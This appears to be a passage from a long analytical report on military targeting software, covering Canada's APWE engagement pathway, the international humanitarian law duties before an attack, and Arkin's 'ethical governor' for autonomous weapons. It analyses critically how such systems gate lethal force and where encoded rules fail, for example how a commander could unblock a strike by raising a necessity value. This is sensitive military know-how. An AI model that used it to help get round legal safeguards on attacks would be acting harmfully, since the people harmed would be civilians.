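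The exercise also couldn't show that following the model had made the APWE better. Many of the features in the table were already in the 2017 design, and the model was still changing after the exercise. Hou (2020), in *IMPACT*, set out an earlier version with six characteristics. It included predictability and agility instead of performance and adaptivity, and it did not include security. The model may still have guided the design before anyone published the model. But users could have liked the APWE because it has a clear checklist, and the exercise did not compare it with a version built on other principles. The designers accept that the exercise tested the model only indirectly, and they call for direct trials.

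Even if the model increases trust, that is useful only if the trust is well founded. Suppose the APWE marks the damage estimate as acceptable for 20 targets but has missed a family at each of two. An operator who approves all 20 strikes and never hears about the families may well rate the software 7 out of 7. If the operator's trust were well founded, they would rely on most of the estimates but check more carefully when, for example, the data about a building was several hours old.

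Trust in a system is "calibrated" when it matches the system's actual reliability. The designers say the APWE contributed to calibrated trust because it kept the status of the engagement visible and stopped engagements that failed the damage estimate. To test this, evaluators would have to include cases where the software is wrong and see whether operators notice. The published accounts describe no such cases. An expert with an hour at the controls can judge whether a screen is clear, but has much less basis for rating the system's resilience or its security against attack.

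The designers' treatment of explanations makes this harder. They distinguish between explanations of how a system reached a decision and explanations that reassure users it is protected, and they say an APWE operator doesn't need to know the detailed inner workings. That is reasonable for encryption, which most people use without understanding it, but less so for a damage estimate, because an operator who can't see that the software assumed an empty building has no reason to question the result.

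### Designers as evaluators

The people who published the favourable evaluation had also designed the APWE. Hou worked on the software, the trust model and the evaluation, and the exercise's joint final report lists two of the APWE's designers among its many authors. The evaluation team was much larger than the Canadian group, so the designers didn't control the whole exercise. But they chose which comments about the APWE to publish, and those comments are almost entirely positive. One expert called the implementation "exemplary, with major enhancements", which could mean that it already had major enhancements or still needed them.

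The Australian organisers' presentation never discusses the APWE by name, so it doesn't provide an independent check. The omission is little evidence against the software, because the presentation covers only a few components individually.

There is still a good case for asking experts at this stage, because a controlled experiment is expensive and its results may be out of date once the designers change the prototype. Seven experienced users can quickly find a missing step, a confusing screen or a procedure that no real headquarters would follow. If the users had said that the APWE got in their way, DRDC would have learned something important without running a large study. Their approval also matters because crews are likely to work around software they dislike. The exercise also showed that the APWE could exchange data with an allied control system, which a Canadian laboratory could hardly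 have established alone.

The feedback is therefore a good reason to continue development and run a proper comparison, but a poor one for putting the APWE on an armed drone. Users may like software that reduces their effort even if they still make the same wrong decisions.

### Since the exercise

No later trial of the APWE appears in the public record. The 2022 article describes further work on the trust model for soldiers working with robots, including an attempt to measure trust while people use a system. It reports plans to build these methods into technology for future military exercises, but gives no new results for the APWE. It also mentions that the researchers' wider approach to designing intelligent systems won Canadian awards in 2020 and 2021, though these don't mean that the armed forces have adopted the software.

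There is also no public evidence that Canada will use the APWE on its new armed drones, or that it has decided against doing so. Armed forces often keep the details of their control stations private, so Canada could adopt the APWE without announcing it, or use parts of the design under another name.

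## The duties before an attack, set against the ten steps

The ten steps of the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement (APWE) cover most of the duties that international humanitarian law (IHL) imposes before an attack. For nearly all of them, though, the software can confirm only that somebody reported carrying them out. No step covers warning civilians or choosing the safest of several targets.

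The duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take, and Articles 50 and 52 cover cases of doubt.

### Who has to comply

According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Of the five countries in the research partnership behind the 2018 exercise, only the United States is not a party to the treaty.

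States outside the treaty must still follow customary international law, the rules that states generally observe because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the general duty to take precautions as Rule 15, as the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia points out. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the duty to verify a target is also customary. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that distinction and proportionality are customary rules as well. The rules on doubt are less settled, because the United States has denied that customary law includes the treaty's presumption about civilian objects.

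The treaty's duties also apply to defensive fire, because Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". A crew that bypasses the pathway to save troops under fire must still verify its target, although it can do less in the time it has.

An attacker must do what is "feasible" to verify the target and choose suitable weapons, and states commonly read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances. A hurried crew may therefore make fewer checks, but it still may not launch an attack that it expects to cause excessive civilian harm, because that ban isn't limited to what is feasible. Queguiner argues in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the precautions are clear standards of conduct, even though their wording is flexible to allow for inevitable mistakes and misjudgements. The software's designers have to turn that wording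 into steps that are either complete or incomplete.

### What each duty asks of a crew

**Verifying the target.** Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, and that the treaty doesn't otherwise forbid attacking it. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck taking rockets to the front meets both conditions. If soldiers then unload the rockets and give the truck to a baker, it probably meets neither, even though it is the same truck the crew identified an hour earlier.

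Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and individuation, which means establishing which particular person or object is the target. A checklist for positive identification (PID) could cover all four. In the earlier example of the man in the grey jacket, the crew may have had good intelligence and correctly concluded that he was a fighter. If a different man came out of the market, the crew's mistake was in individuation.

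Sari argues that the duty attaches to the actual person or object selected, and continues until the attacker has identified it. He is writing about weapons that find their own targets, but the same reasoning applies to a crew that loses sight of a man. The crew has not verified its target until it has good reason to believe that the man leaving the market is the one who entered. The law therefore supports resetting the PID step after a serious loss of contact, though not after every brief interruption.

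**Resolving doubt.** Under Article 50(1), an attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) requires an attacker in doubt to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not contributing to military action. A checklist could offer "in doubt" as an answer and treat it as a "no". But the designers would have to tell crews what counts as doubt, because the law doesn't require absolute certainty, and a crew that reported every slight uncertainty could never complete the step.

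**Choosing means and methods.** Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and tactics, to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. The corresponding APWE steps are the collateral damage estimate (CDE) and the weapon plan. Software could run the estimate for every missile on the aircraft and show which would do the least harm, but the best precaution may be something other than the choice of missile.

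Trumbull imagines a weapon that recognises armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If 30 buses came within its view during the morning school run, it would misidentify about three. At night, when the buses are empty and parked at schools, the operator could keep the weapon away from those locations, which would greatly reduce the danger to children even though the error rate is the same. A program that compares only warheads would not consider the option of waiting until night.

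**Choosing between targets.** When an attacker can get a similar military advantage from several targets, Article 57(3) requires it to choose the one whose attack it expects to endanger civilians least. To cut a supply road, for example, a commander might be able to destroy either a bridge in a village or one in open country. The APWE begins after the crew has a potential target, so it doesn't prompt anyone to look for the other bridge.

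Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if the facts change or if the target turns out to have special protection. The closest APWE step is continuous eyes on target. An interlock can hold the weapon back if the tasking authority withdraws permission before release, but someone first has to notice that the facts have changed, for example that a child is on the roof.

A fighter may also surrender after the tasking authority has approved the strike. Article 41 protects anyone whom an attacker should, in the circumstances, recognise as surrendering or as too badly wounded to defend himself. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that what an attacker should recognise depends on what he can find out. Soldiers clearing a trench can see and hear a wounded man, while a pilot overhead often can't. A drone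 crew that has watched the same courtyard for hours may see considerably more than a fast-jet pilot, so it has less excuse for missing a white flag.

**Warning civilians.** Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. A warning would often defeat the purpose of a strike on one man, because he would leave. A warning may be possible before an attack on a weapons store that the enemy can't quickly empty. The APWE's ten steps don't include a warning, so a crew could complete all of them without anyone considering a warning.

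In the table, "performance" means the software's own records can show that somebody carried out the duty. "Attestation only" means they can show only that somebody reported or approved it.

| Duty | APWE step | What the software can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target, Article 57(2)(a)(i) | PID checklist; continuous eyes on target | Attestation only |
| Treat a doubtful person as a civilian, Article 50(1) | PID checklist, if it asks about doubt | Attestation only |
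| Presume that a doubtful house or school is civilian, Article 52(3) | PID checklist, if it asks about doubt | Attestation only |
| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, Article 57(2)(a)(ii) | CDE; weapon plan | Attestation only: the software may have compared several weapons, but it can't tell whether the crew considered every feasible option |
| Refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive harm, Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | CDE; request to release the weapon | Attestation only |
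| Cancel or suspend when the facts require it, Article 57(2)(b) | Continuous eyes on target | Neither, unless somebody orders a halt; an interlock can then confirm that it held the weapon |
| Warn civilians where circumstances permit, Article 57(2)(c) | None | Neither |
| Choose the least dangerous of similar targets, Article 57(3) | None | Neither |
| Obtain the tasking authority's permission, under orders rather than Article 57 | Both authorisation requests | Performance |

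The software is most reliable on the last row, where the requirement comes from military orders. It can confirm that an officer granted permission because the officer does so in the software, whereas the legal duties mostly concern people and objects outside it.

### Why a casualty estimate can't settle proportionality

The proportionality rule compares the expected civilian harm with the "concrete and direct" military advantage anticipated. A collateral damage estimate (CDE) covers all or part of the harm, but not the military advantage.

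Suppose software estimates that a strike on a rocket launcher beside some houses would kill two civilians. The launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, and the aircraft has five minutes to stop it. A commander could reasonably conclude that two expected deaths would not be excessive. Now suppose the launcher has no rockets and a broken engine, and will stay there until it is towed next week. The estimate is still two deaths, but the military advantage is much smaller, and the commander should probably refuse the strike.

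None of the APWE's ten steps requires anyone to state the military advantage. The tasking authority may know it from other sources, or the crew may explain it in a request. But the crew can complete the CDE, send the weapon plan and receive approval without leaving any record of the advantage the commander weighed against the expected deaths.

The treaty's wording excludes remote or speculative benefits, such as the hope that a strike will eventually weaken the enemy's morale. Even a concrete benefit can be hard to estimate. Destroying a radio may matter little on a quiet day but be decisive during an assault, and the crew watching the radio may not know that an assault is planned.

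The harm side also has several components. The treaty counts civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects and any combination of them, so a forecast of deaths alone leaves out a destroyed water pump. A single number can also hide a large difference in risk. One strike might be almost certain to kill two civilians, while another might have a 90% chance of killing none and a 10% chance of killing 20. Both average about two deaths, since 0.1 × 20 = 2. Article 57 doesn't specify whether a commander should compare averages or give extra weight to the worst outcome.

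Even with good estimates of H and M, a program would need a rule for deciding when H is excessive. The treaty provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A designer who supplied one would be making the central judgment months before the attack, without knowing its circumstances.

The numerical limits that armed forces set on expected civilian deaths determine who has to approve a strike, not whether the deaths would be excessive. If the limit is five, killing three civilians to destroy one spare radio could still be excessive. A strike above the limit may be lawful, but it needs approval from somebody more senior.

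The other precautions still apply when the expected harm is proportionate. If a large bomb would kill four civilians and a small missile would achieve the same military result but kill only one, using the bomb breaches the duty to minimise harm, even if four deaths would not be excessive. Using the missile may still be unlawful if the military advantage is too small to justify one death.

The target must also be lawful. Sari points out that verification has to come before any proportionality assessment, because the proportionality rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. The APWE correctly puts the PID before the CDE, but if the PID is wrong, even an accurate forecast of zero casualties can't make the target lawful.

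In Trumbull's account, the law requires commanders to make reasonable assessments in good faith, using the information they have or reasonably should have. It doesn't require them to be right every time, and two reasonable commanders may reach different conclusions about the same attack. A program that assesses proportionality is therefore hard to test, because close cases have no agreed answer to check it against.

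Software can still help by making the comparison explicit. Before the tasking authority approves release, the software could show the expected harm, the stated advantage, how old the information is, and any option that would harm fewer people. It could also require a written reason for the decision, which the tasking authority would still have to make.

### Would a pathway make attacks more lawful?

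The strongest argument for a pathway is that it helps prevent omissions. Crew A in the 2015 trial struck without checking for collateral damage, and a mandatory step would have made that harder. Software can also speed up checks, so more of them are feasible before the opportunity to strike passes.

The pathway makes some unlawful attacks less likely, even if it doesn't make anybody a better judge of video. A crew that would have forgotten the check may instead complete the form without doing it. Crew A, for example, could have entered "no civilians seen" after a quick glance and still fired. But the pilot and the tasking authority can catch a careless entry before the strike, whereas an omission may go unnoticed until afterwards.

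It could also involve a legal adviser while the plan can still change. A request that contains the damage estimate and the weapon plan gives the adviser specifics to question. The APWE has no view for legal advisers, but adding one would be fairly easy.

Lawyers can contribute even earlier by helping to write the checklist. In *Responsible by Design* (2025), GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government set up, recommends building legal and ethical compliance into military AI from the earliest stages of development. But a lawyer who approved the checklist last year can't know who is in the courtyard today, so early advice doesn't replace advice on the particular strike.

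The most serious objection is that people may fill in the software's required entries without exercising the judgment the law requires. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, describes the American distinction between human control and human judgment: an operator with complete control over a weapon may still use it unwisely. An interlock strengthens control by preventing the weapon from firing without permission, but it doesn't improve the judgment of the person who gives permission.

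Supporters can answer that a good form prompts judgment. Answering "How did you rule out the second man?" takes more thought than ticking a box marked "identified", so designers should prefer questions about evidence. But even these can become routine. By the thirtieth strike, an officer may be pasting in the same sentence about why the harm is not excessive. Supervisors would have to read a sample of the answers and challenge the empty ones, or the written reasons would soon be little more useful than ticked boxes.

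Crews may also mistake their orders for the law. The US military's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) explains that rules of engagement (ROE) combine national policy goals, mission requirements and law, and help leaders control the transition from peace to war. A green block for "ROE satisfied" therefore covers several kinds of requirement, but a crew could easily read it as "lawful".

An investigator who sees only a failed ROE check could also make the opposite mistake and classify the incident as a violation of IHL. If a crew destroys a bridge that its commander had ordered it to spare, it has disobeyed an order, but it hasn't necessarily broken IHL.

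Designers could label each item as law, order or both, and name the authority behind it. Some crews under pressure will probably look at the colour and ignore the label, but the labels would still help the lawyer during the strike and the investigator afterwards.

The case for the pathway is good where crews forget steps or fire without permission, but much weaker where they misjudge what they see. Misidentification has caused a large share of civilian casualties, so a pathway that only tracks whether steps were completed could improve procedure considerably while preventing few of the worst mistakes.

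### What a log can prove

A complete record is useful evidence, but it isn't proof that an attack was lawful. A reliable log can show who was signed in, what they entered and when, which version of the software was running and what it displayed, but not that an entry was true or that anybody read the screen.

Investigators can generally use logs to detect a careless check more reliably than to confirm a careful one. If a pilot confirms a 12-item positive identification (PID) checklist four seconds after receiving it, they have good evidence that the pilot didn't read it carefully. If the pilot takes four minutes, they can't conclude that the pilot did read it carefully, because the pilot may have spent the time on the radio.

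A log can show that a sensor operator reported losing the target and later finding it again, and that nobody repeated the identification, but not what the operator honestly believed about the man who came out of the market. For that, investigators would need the video, the radio recordings and the operator's own account. They would also need to know who was using the workstation, because a colleague can act under someone else's login.

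**The commander.** *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes the "Rendulic Rule", from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. The rule requires courts to assess a commander's decision on the information reasonably available at the time. A log can preserve much of that information, which may protect a commander who approved a strike on evidence that later turned out to be false. It can also count against a commander who approved a strike while the screen showed a six-hour-old estimate. But the log won't include anything the commander learned from a phone call or briefing outside the system.

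The Council of the EU warns in its guidance for EU-led operations that excessive collateral damage may expose military personnel and commanders to legal proceedings, including prosecution. Logs from many strikes could also be relevant to whether a commander met the duty to supervise. If 40 consecutive checklists took less than five seconds each, the commander had a warning that something was wrong, even if nobody looked at the data.

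Suppose the software displayed zero expected casualties when its own tables should have produced six. The log would indicate a fault in the software, and investigators could repeat the calculation with the same version and inputs. The log wouldn't show whether the developer knew about the fault, had warned the customer or had followed the specification. That information would be in contracts, test results and design documents. Article 57(2)(a) applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, which usually excludes a distant programmer, although the programmer or the company may have other legal obligations.

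A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if nobody can establish which officer made the error. A log can help prove that its forces carried out the strike and show what precautions they took. But the state usually holds the log and may keep it secret, so the families of the dead may never see it. An independent copy, or at least a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, would make the evidence more credible.

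West argues that command and state responsibility are enough to maintain accountability when armed forces use AI. She says commanders who are legally liable for a system need it to behave predictably and need trained, disciplined people to operate it. She also discusses a non-binding declaration on military AI, which the United States developed and 54 states had endorsed by September 2024. Under the declaration, states should make the methods, data and documentation behind these systems auditable by their own defence personnel. That would help investigators trace a fault through the software, but outsiders would still have to rely on the state's account because the auditing is internal.

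### Does the software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say this obligation is arguably also part of customary international law and would therefore bind states outside the treaty, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree.

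Scholars can also disagree about whether a decision aid falls within Article 36. Sari treats autonomous weapons as weapons because they apply force directly, and distinguishes them from decision-support systems, which only inform people. On that basis, a screen that displays ten coloured blocks isn't a weapon. But Article 36 also covers any "means or method of warfare", which is broader than "weapon", and Assaad and Dorsey want legal reviews to cover AI decision support that militaries use in targeting.

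Whether the software needs legal review should depend on what it does. It is hard to describe a status board as a means of warfare, or to imagine a law that would prohibit it. The case for review is stronger for software that calculates expected casualties, because a consistent error could contribute to unlawful attacks. It is strongest for an interlock, because an interlock is part of the mechanism that releases the weapon. Reviewers would need to test whether the interlock reliably blocks unauthorised release and whether it ever prevents a crew from aborting an attack.

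A state that is unsure whether Article 36 applies could carry out the review anyway. The review would cost little compared with an armed drone, and lawyers would see the software before anyone depended on it.

Passing a review wouldn't make the software's later use lawful. Assaad and Dorsey observe that even Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that produce potential targets, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria. They are concerned about how a force uses such systems, including the speed of targeting and the number of targets. For the APWE, this means reviewing the working conditions as well as the code. A tasking authority who can question each of three requests a day probably can't do the same with 60 an hour.

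Software also changes after its review. Assaad and Dorsey cite Project Maven, an American system that began as a video analysis tool and was later repurposed by its operators for targeting, and they argue that such a shift in function calls for a new review. The APWE changed in a similar way. Its 2017 design was for a drone crew, but in the 2018 exercise it served a single operator with a mixed fleet and produced damage estimates automatically. A review of the 2017 design would therefore have been inadequate for using the 2018 version in a real operation.

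Most changes to the encoded rules would be smaller. For example, if the usual tasking authority may approve attacks expected to kill up to five civilians, a commander might lower that limit to two. Such an order doesn't create a new weapon, and a full weapons review for each one would be impractical. But somebody still has to check that the software implements the order correctly. If the order permits approval of "up to two" deaths and a programmer writes "fewer than two", the software will give the wrong answer when exactly two deaths are expected.

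A legal adviser should compare the encoded rule with the order, and testers should run the rule on cases with known answers, including borderline ones. They should also rerun older cases, since a correction to one template can break another. The log needs to record which version applied to each strike, and crews need to know what has changed.

The software needs a separate rule for orders that change during an engagement. Suppose the tasking authority approves release at 14:20, with two expected deaths, and the commander lowers the limit on expected deaths to zero at 14:22. If the crew is ready to fire at 14:23, the software should return the request rather than rely on the old approval, so that somebody with authority under the new order can decide.

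A new method of estimating casualties is a larger change than a new limit because it can alter the result for every strike, so it probably warrants a new review of that function. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review before deployment is no longer enough for software that keeps learning in service, and that states may need to review such software continuously or at intervals.

The designers must also decide who may edit which rules. A commander can relax a restriction that exists only as policy, such as the order to spare a bridge, but cannot waive the duty to verify a target. If both can be edited in the same settings menu, a commander who means to loosen the rules of engagement could remove a legal safeguard by mistake. The software should keep the items that implement Article 57 under separate control, while letting commanders change their own orders.

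## The ethical governor: encoding the legal tests themselves

The Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement (APWE) mostly records legal judgments that people have made. In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed software that would automate many of those judgments. He designed his "ethical governor" for an armed robot that can select and attack targets on its own. The software tests each proposed attack against encoded rules and blocks any that fail.

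The US Army Research Office paid for the work, and Arkin's group built a prototype in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In his 2007 report, quoted by Schneier in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

The ethical governor is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) places the software between the program that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that performs them. When that program issues a command to fire, the governor can let it through, replace it with an acceptable alternative or cancel it.

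### Rules as prohibitions and obligations

The governor stores each rule as a constraint. Prohibitions describe situations in which the robot must not fire, and come from the law of war or the rules of engagement (ROE). Obligations describe situations in which it must fire, and come only from the ROE, since the law restricts attacks but doesn't order them.

Each constraint has a description for people and a logical expression for the software. The constraint on cultural property, for example, is described as a ban on attacking buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its logical expression is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which is true when the software has identified a target that is close to a cultural site.

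The description forbids attacking the building, while the expression forbids attacking anything near it. The broader version is usually safer for civilians, but it could stop the robot from defending troops against a gunman beside a museum. Somebody also has to decide what distance counts as "close", and a programmer who makes these choices is partly writing the rule.

The governor keeps the legal rules in long-term memory and the rules of engagement for each mission in short-term memory. Changing a legal rule requires two-key permission.

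### Testing a proposed attack

A proposed attack has to get through five stages:

1. The software turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone", meaning an area where the mission allows attacks. It produces a fresh set each time the robot proposes an action.
2. It compares its certainty about the target's identity with a threshold that the mission's planners set in advance.
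3. It checks every active prohibition, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack if none of them applies.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point with acceptable expected harm, and blocks the attack if it can't find any.

These tests amount to the following condition:

**G = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ K**

G is true when the governor permits the attack. D means the software has identified the target with enough certainty, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and K means the search found an acceptable option. The formula resembles the APWE's release condition, except that D depends on the software's own classification of the target, whereas the APWE's identification term was true if a crew had completed a checklist.

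The governor withholds permission by default because of the obligations. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue that a robot should kill only when its orders require it, not whenever no rule prohibits it. A robot with no obligations loaded can't attack anybody. The rule also makes responsibility easier to trace, because every attack depends on an instruction that somebody wrote.

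This default gives less protection when information is missing. In the published design, a prohibition applies only if the software has the statements that trigger it. If a hospital isn't on the map and the sensors don't recognise it, the software never generates the statement that the target is near a medical facility, so the prohibition that depends on that statement doesn't apply. A more cautious design would also require evidence that somebody had recently searched the area for protected sites.

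### Finding a weapon and a release point

The last stage is Arkin's version of the proportionality rule. It uses the target's level of "military necessity", from 1 to 5, and a table showing how much collateral damage each level allows. Level 1 allows none, level 2 low, levels 3 and 4 medium, and level 5 high.

The software starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It considers each release point from which that weapon would work, discards any that would breach a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" for each of the others from structural damage and casualties. If the lowest estimate is within the limit for the target's necessity, the software selects that weapon and release point. If not, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon meets the limit, it blocks the attack.

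Arkin and colleagues used hypothetical weapon data. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a chain gun had a 2% chance of success and could harm civilians within one foot. The figures were 20% and 20 feet for a Hellfire missile, and 90% and 2,000 feet for a GBU-12 bomb.

The search stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it could choose a bomb that would probably kill one civilian without checking whether a missile would kill none. A commander might still have good reason to prefer the bomb, because the missile fails four times out of five in this data. But the law requires feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, and the software doesn't compare the harm each weapon would cause.

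The table has another problem at level 5, where it permits even the highest category of damage. The software would still search for the least harmful release point, but the table would not rule out any attack. Under the law, expected civilian harm matters however important the target is.

Even so, unlike the APWE's ten steps, the governor can't run until somebody states a value for the military side of the comparison. A lawyer can later ask why a convoy was a 2 and not a 1.

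### A convoy beside a hospital

In one published demonstration, a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy in a kill zone. A hospital is to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The drone's control program tries to attack every enemy it identifies, so the governor is the only restraint.

No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies. The report sets the military necessity at 2, which it calls "relatively low" when introducing the mission and "moderate" when describing this strike. The table allows low collateral damage at level 2.

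The software tries the GBU-12 first. It rejects a release point from which the bomb would damage the hospital, and the necessity level rules out damage to the apartment building. It then finds a release point that spares both buildings. It permits a GBU-12 to be dropped from there, even though the people in the taxi may die.

| Input | Who or what supplies it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicles are an enemy convoy | Sensors and classification software | A convoy of aid trucks triggers the obligation to attack |
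| The certainty threshold | People planning the mission | A low threshold lets through a doubtful identification |
| The hospital's location | Maps, intelligence or sensors | No prohibition protects the hospital |
| The people in the apartments and taxi | Sensors or estimates | The software compares release points using false casualty figures |
| Military necessity of 2 | People planning the mission | At 1 this strike is forbidden; at 5 the table allows high damage |
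| Weapon effects | Tables that specialists prepare in advance | The software misjudges the harm at every release point |
| The kill zone and the obligation | The authors of the ROE and those who encode them | The robot attacks where or when the commander didn't intend |

The researchers supplied the facts in the simulator, and the software reached the intended result from them. The demonstration did not test whether a robot could obtain those facts over a real town.

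If the hospital is missing from the data, the software no longer has a basis for rejecting the release point that would damage it, and may even select that point if it is farther from the taxi. The software again permits firing, and a log would show no breach of any prohibition.

Whether a planner enters a necessity level of 1 or 2 could also determine whether the people in the taxi live or die. At level 1, the software would reject the bomb because of the taxi, then look for a way to use a Hellfire without collateral damage. If it found none, the drone would fly on.

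Arkin's group also designed a response to mistakes found after a strike. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes software that compares the expected damage with the damage found afterwards. If the damage is worse than expected, the software raises a variable that the researchers call "guilt", although they don't claim that the robot feels anything. As the variable rises, the software disables the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them.

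In their example, a robot drops a bomb expecting no civilian casualties, and ground forces then find two civilians dead. The response can limit further harm only if someone finds and reports the dead. The formula also adds less guilt when military necessity is greater, so the same two deaths restrict the robot less on an important mission. The researchers chose the weights arbitrarily and described them as placeholders.

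### Accepting responsibility before the mission

Arkin and colleagues paired the governor with a "responsibility advisor", a program that an operator must go through before the robot starts its mission. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, which the program checks against a central record. The operator then chooses from missions that a commander has already screened.

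The program presents the mission's obligations one at a time, with case studies from the news, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator must accept each one. The operator then types their name to take responsibility, and the program passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

The APWE requires permission once the crew has a target, so the tasking authority can judge that particular strike. The advisor requires acceptance earlier, when the operator can judge whether "attack enemy convoys" is a sensible rule but can't know what will be beside a convoy when the robot attacks it. Because the operator has already accepted, the robot doesn't have to wait for headquarters to answer during the engagement.

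As with the APWE's checklists, operators may come to accept the obligations without reading them. In the published test, one experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions. The researchers were still studying whether the advisor made users more likely to follow the law.

An operator can also override the governor during the mission. One person can stop an attack immediately, without reading an explanation first. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The program shows the rules the attack would violate, and the operator must acknowledge each one. The program then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

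Arkin and colleagues suggest that designers might be wise to leave out the power to force an attack, so that the system can err only by not firing. This would protect civilians from some deliberate abuses. But if a faulty rule blocked a shot in defence of friendly troops, nobody could correct it in time.

The published override logic also has a flaw. It combines the governor's permission, G, with the operator's override, V, using "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true:

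**Final permission = G ⊕ V**

Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it. Both inputs are true, so the weapon can't fire. A child then walks into view and the governor withdraws its permission. If the operator's override is still on, exactly one input is true and the formula permits firing. The requirement for a second person should prevent this, but only if the software detects that the override now authorises an attack instead of stopping one. A separate stop signal that always blocks the weapon would be safer.

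### Disputes over rules, sensors and numbers

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that fully autonomous weapons could not follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and military necessity, even with the compliance software that roboticists had proposed. One difficulty is that terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" have no fixed boundary, so a programmer can't list every situation they cover. Schmitt, who co-wrote the earlier work on uncertainty in targeting, published a reply disagreeing with the report.

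Arkin told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". He is right about some rules, since a computer can check whether coordinates lie inside a kill zone at least as well as a lawyer can. But his table of necessity levels doesn't capture what "excessive" means. It replaces the legal judgment with a policy that is easier to compute, and people would have to decide whether that policy was acceptable.

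*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs a choice in which one option is morally better, but no computer can work out which. Doing so would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. The paper's result limits any claim that a machine could settle all moral questions, but it has little bearing on the governor, which checks a finite list of conditions and can always finish.

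Perception is a more serious practical problem. Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty, but they acknowledge that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. They expect robots to do better than people eventually, because robots can process more data and combine more kinds of sensor. A robot also has no need to shoot in self-defence, so it can move closer and look again when it is unsure.

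This last advantage is real compared with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, but much smaller compared with the drone crews for whom Canada designed the APWE, since they aren't in danger from the target either. More sensors would also help less with facts that can't be seen, such as whether a man carrying a rifle is a fighter or a shopkeeper guarding his stock.

The researchers defend the invented numbers by saying the prototype was a proof of concept. That is fair for a prototype, but a working version would need real values, and the people choosing them may want the strike to go ahead. A commander could turn a blocked attack into a permitted one by raising the target's necessity from 2 to 3.

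*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* criticises the governor on similar grounds. It calls the comparison with Watt's device dangerously misleading, because the designer or operator of a war robot has a conflict of interests that the original governor didn't involve. The owner of a steam engine loses money if it runs out of control, but an armed force may regard its own governor as an obstacle. Two-person overrides and reports to lawyers reduce this risk, but they don't cover a commander who gets the same result as an override by changing a number before the mission.

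Arkin argues that robots could behave better than soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities, not that they would behave perfectly. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, replies that this argument relies on a disputed moral framework that judges weapons mainly by their consequences. But he accepts that confining autonomous weapons to narrow settings may make it much easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

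In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. The governor's obligations show why someone might hold that view. A soldier can spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill, but a robot would attack if an obligation applied and it had an acceptable weapon.

### From logical rules to language models

Arkin told Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes Arkin's moral case for autonomy as the most compelling of its kind, but calls some of his architecture "already dated".

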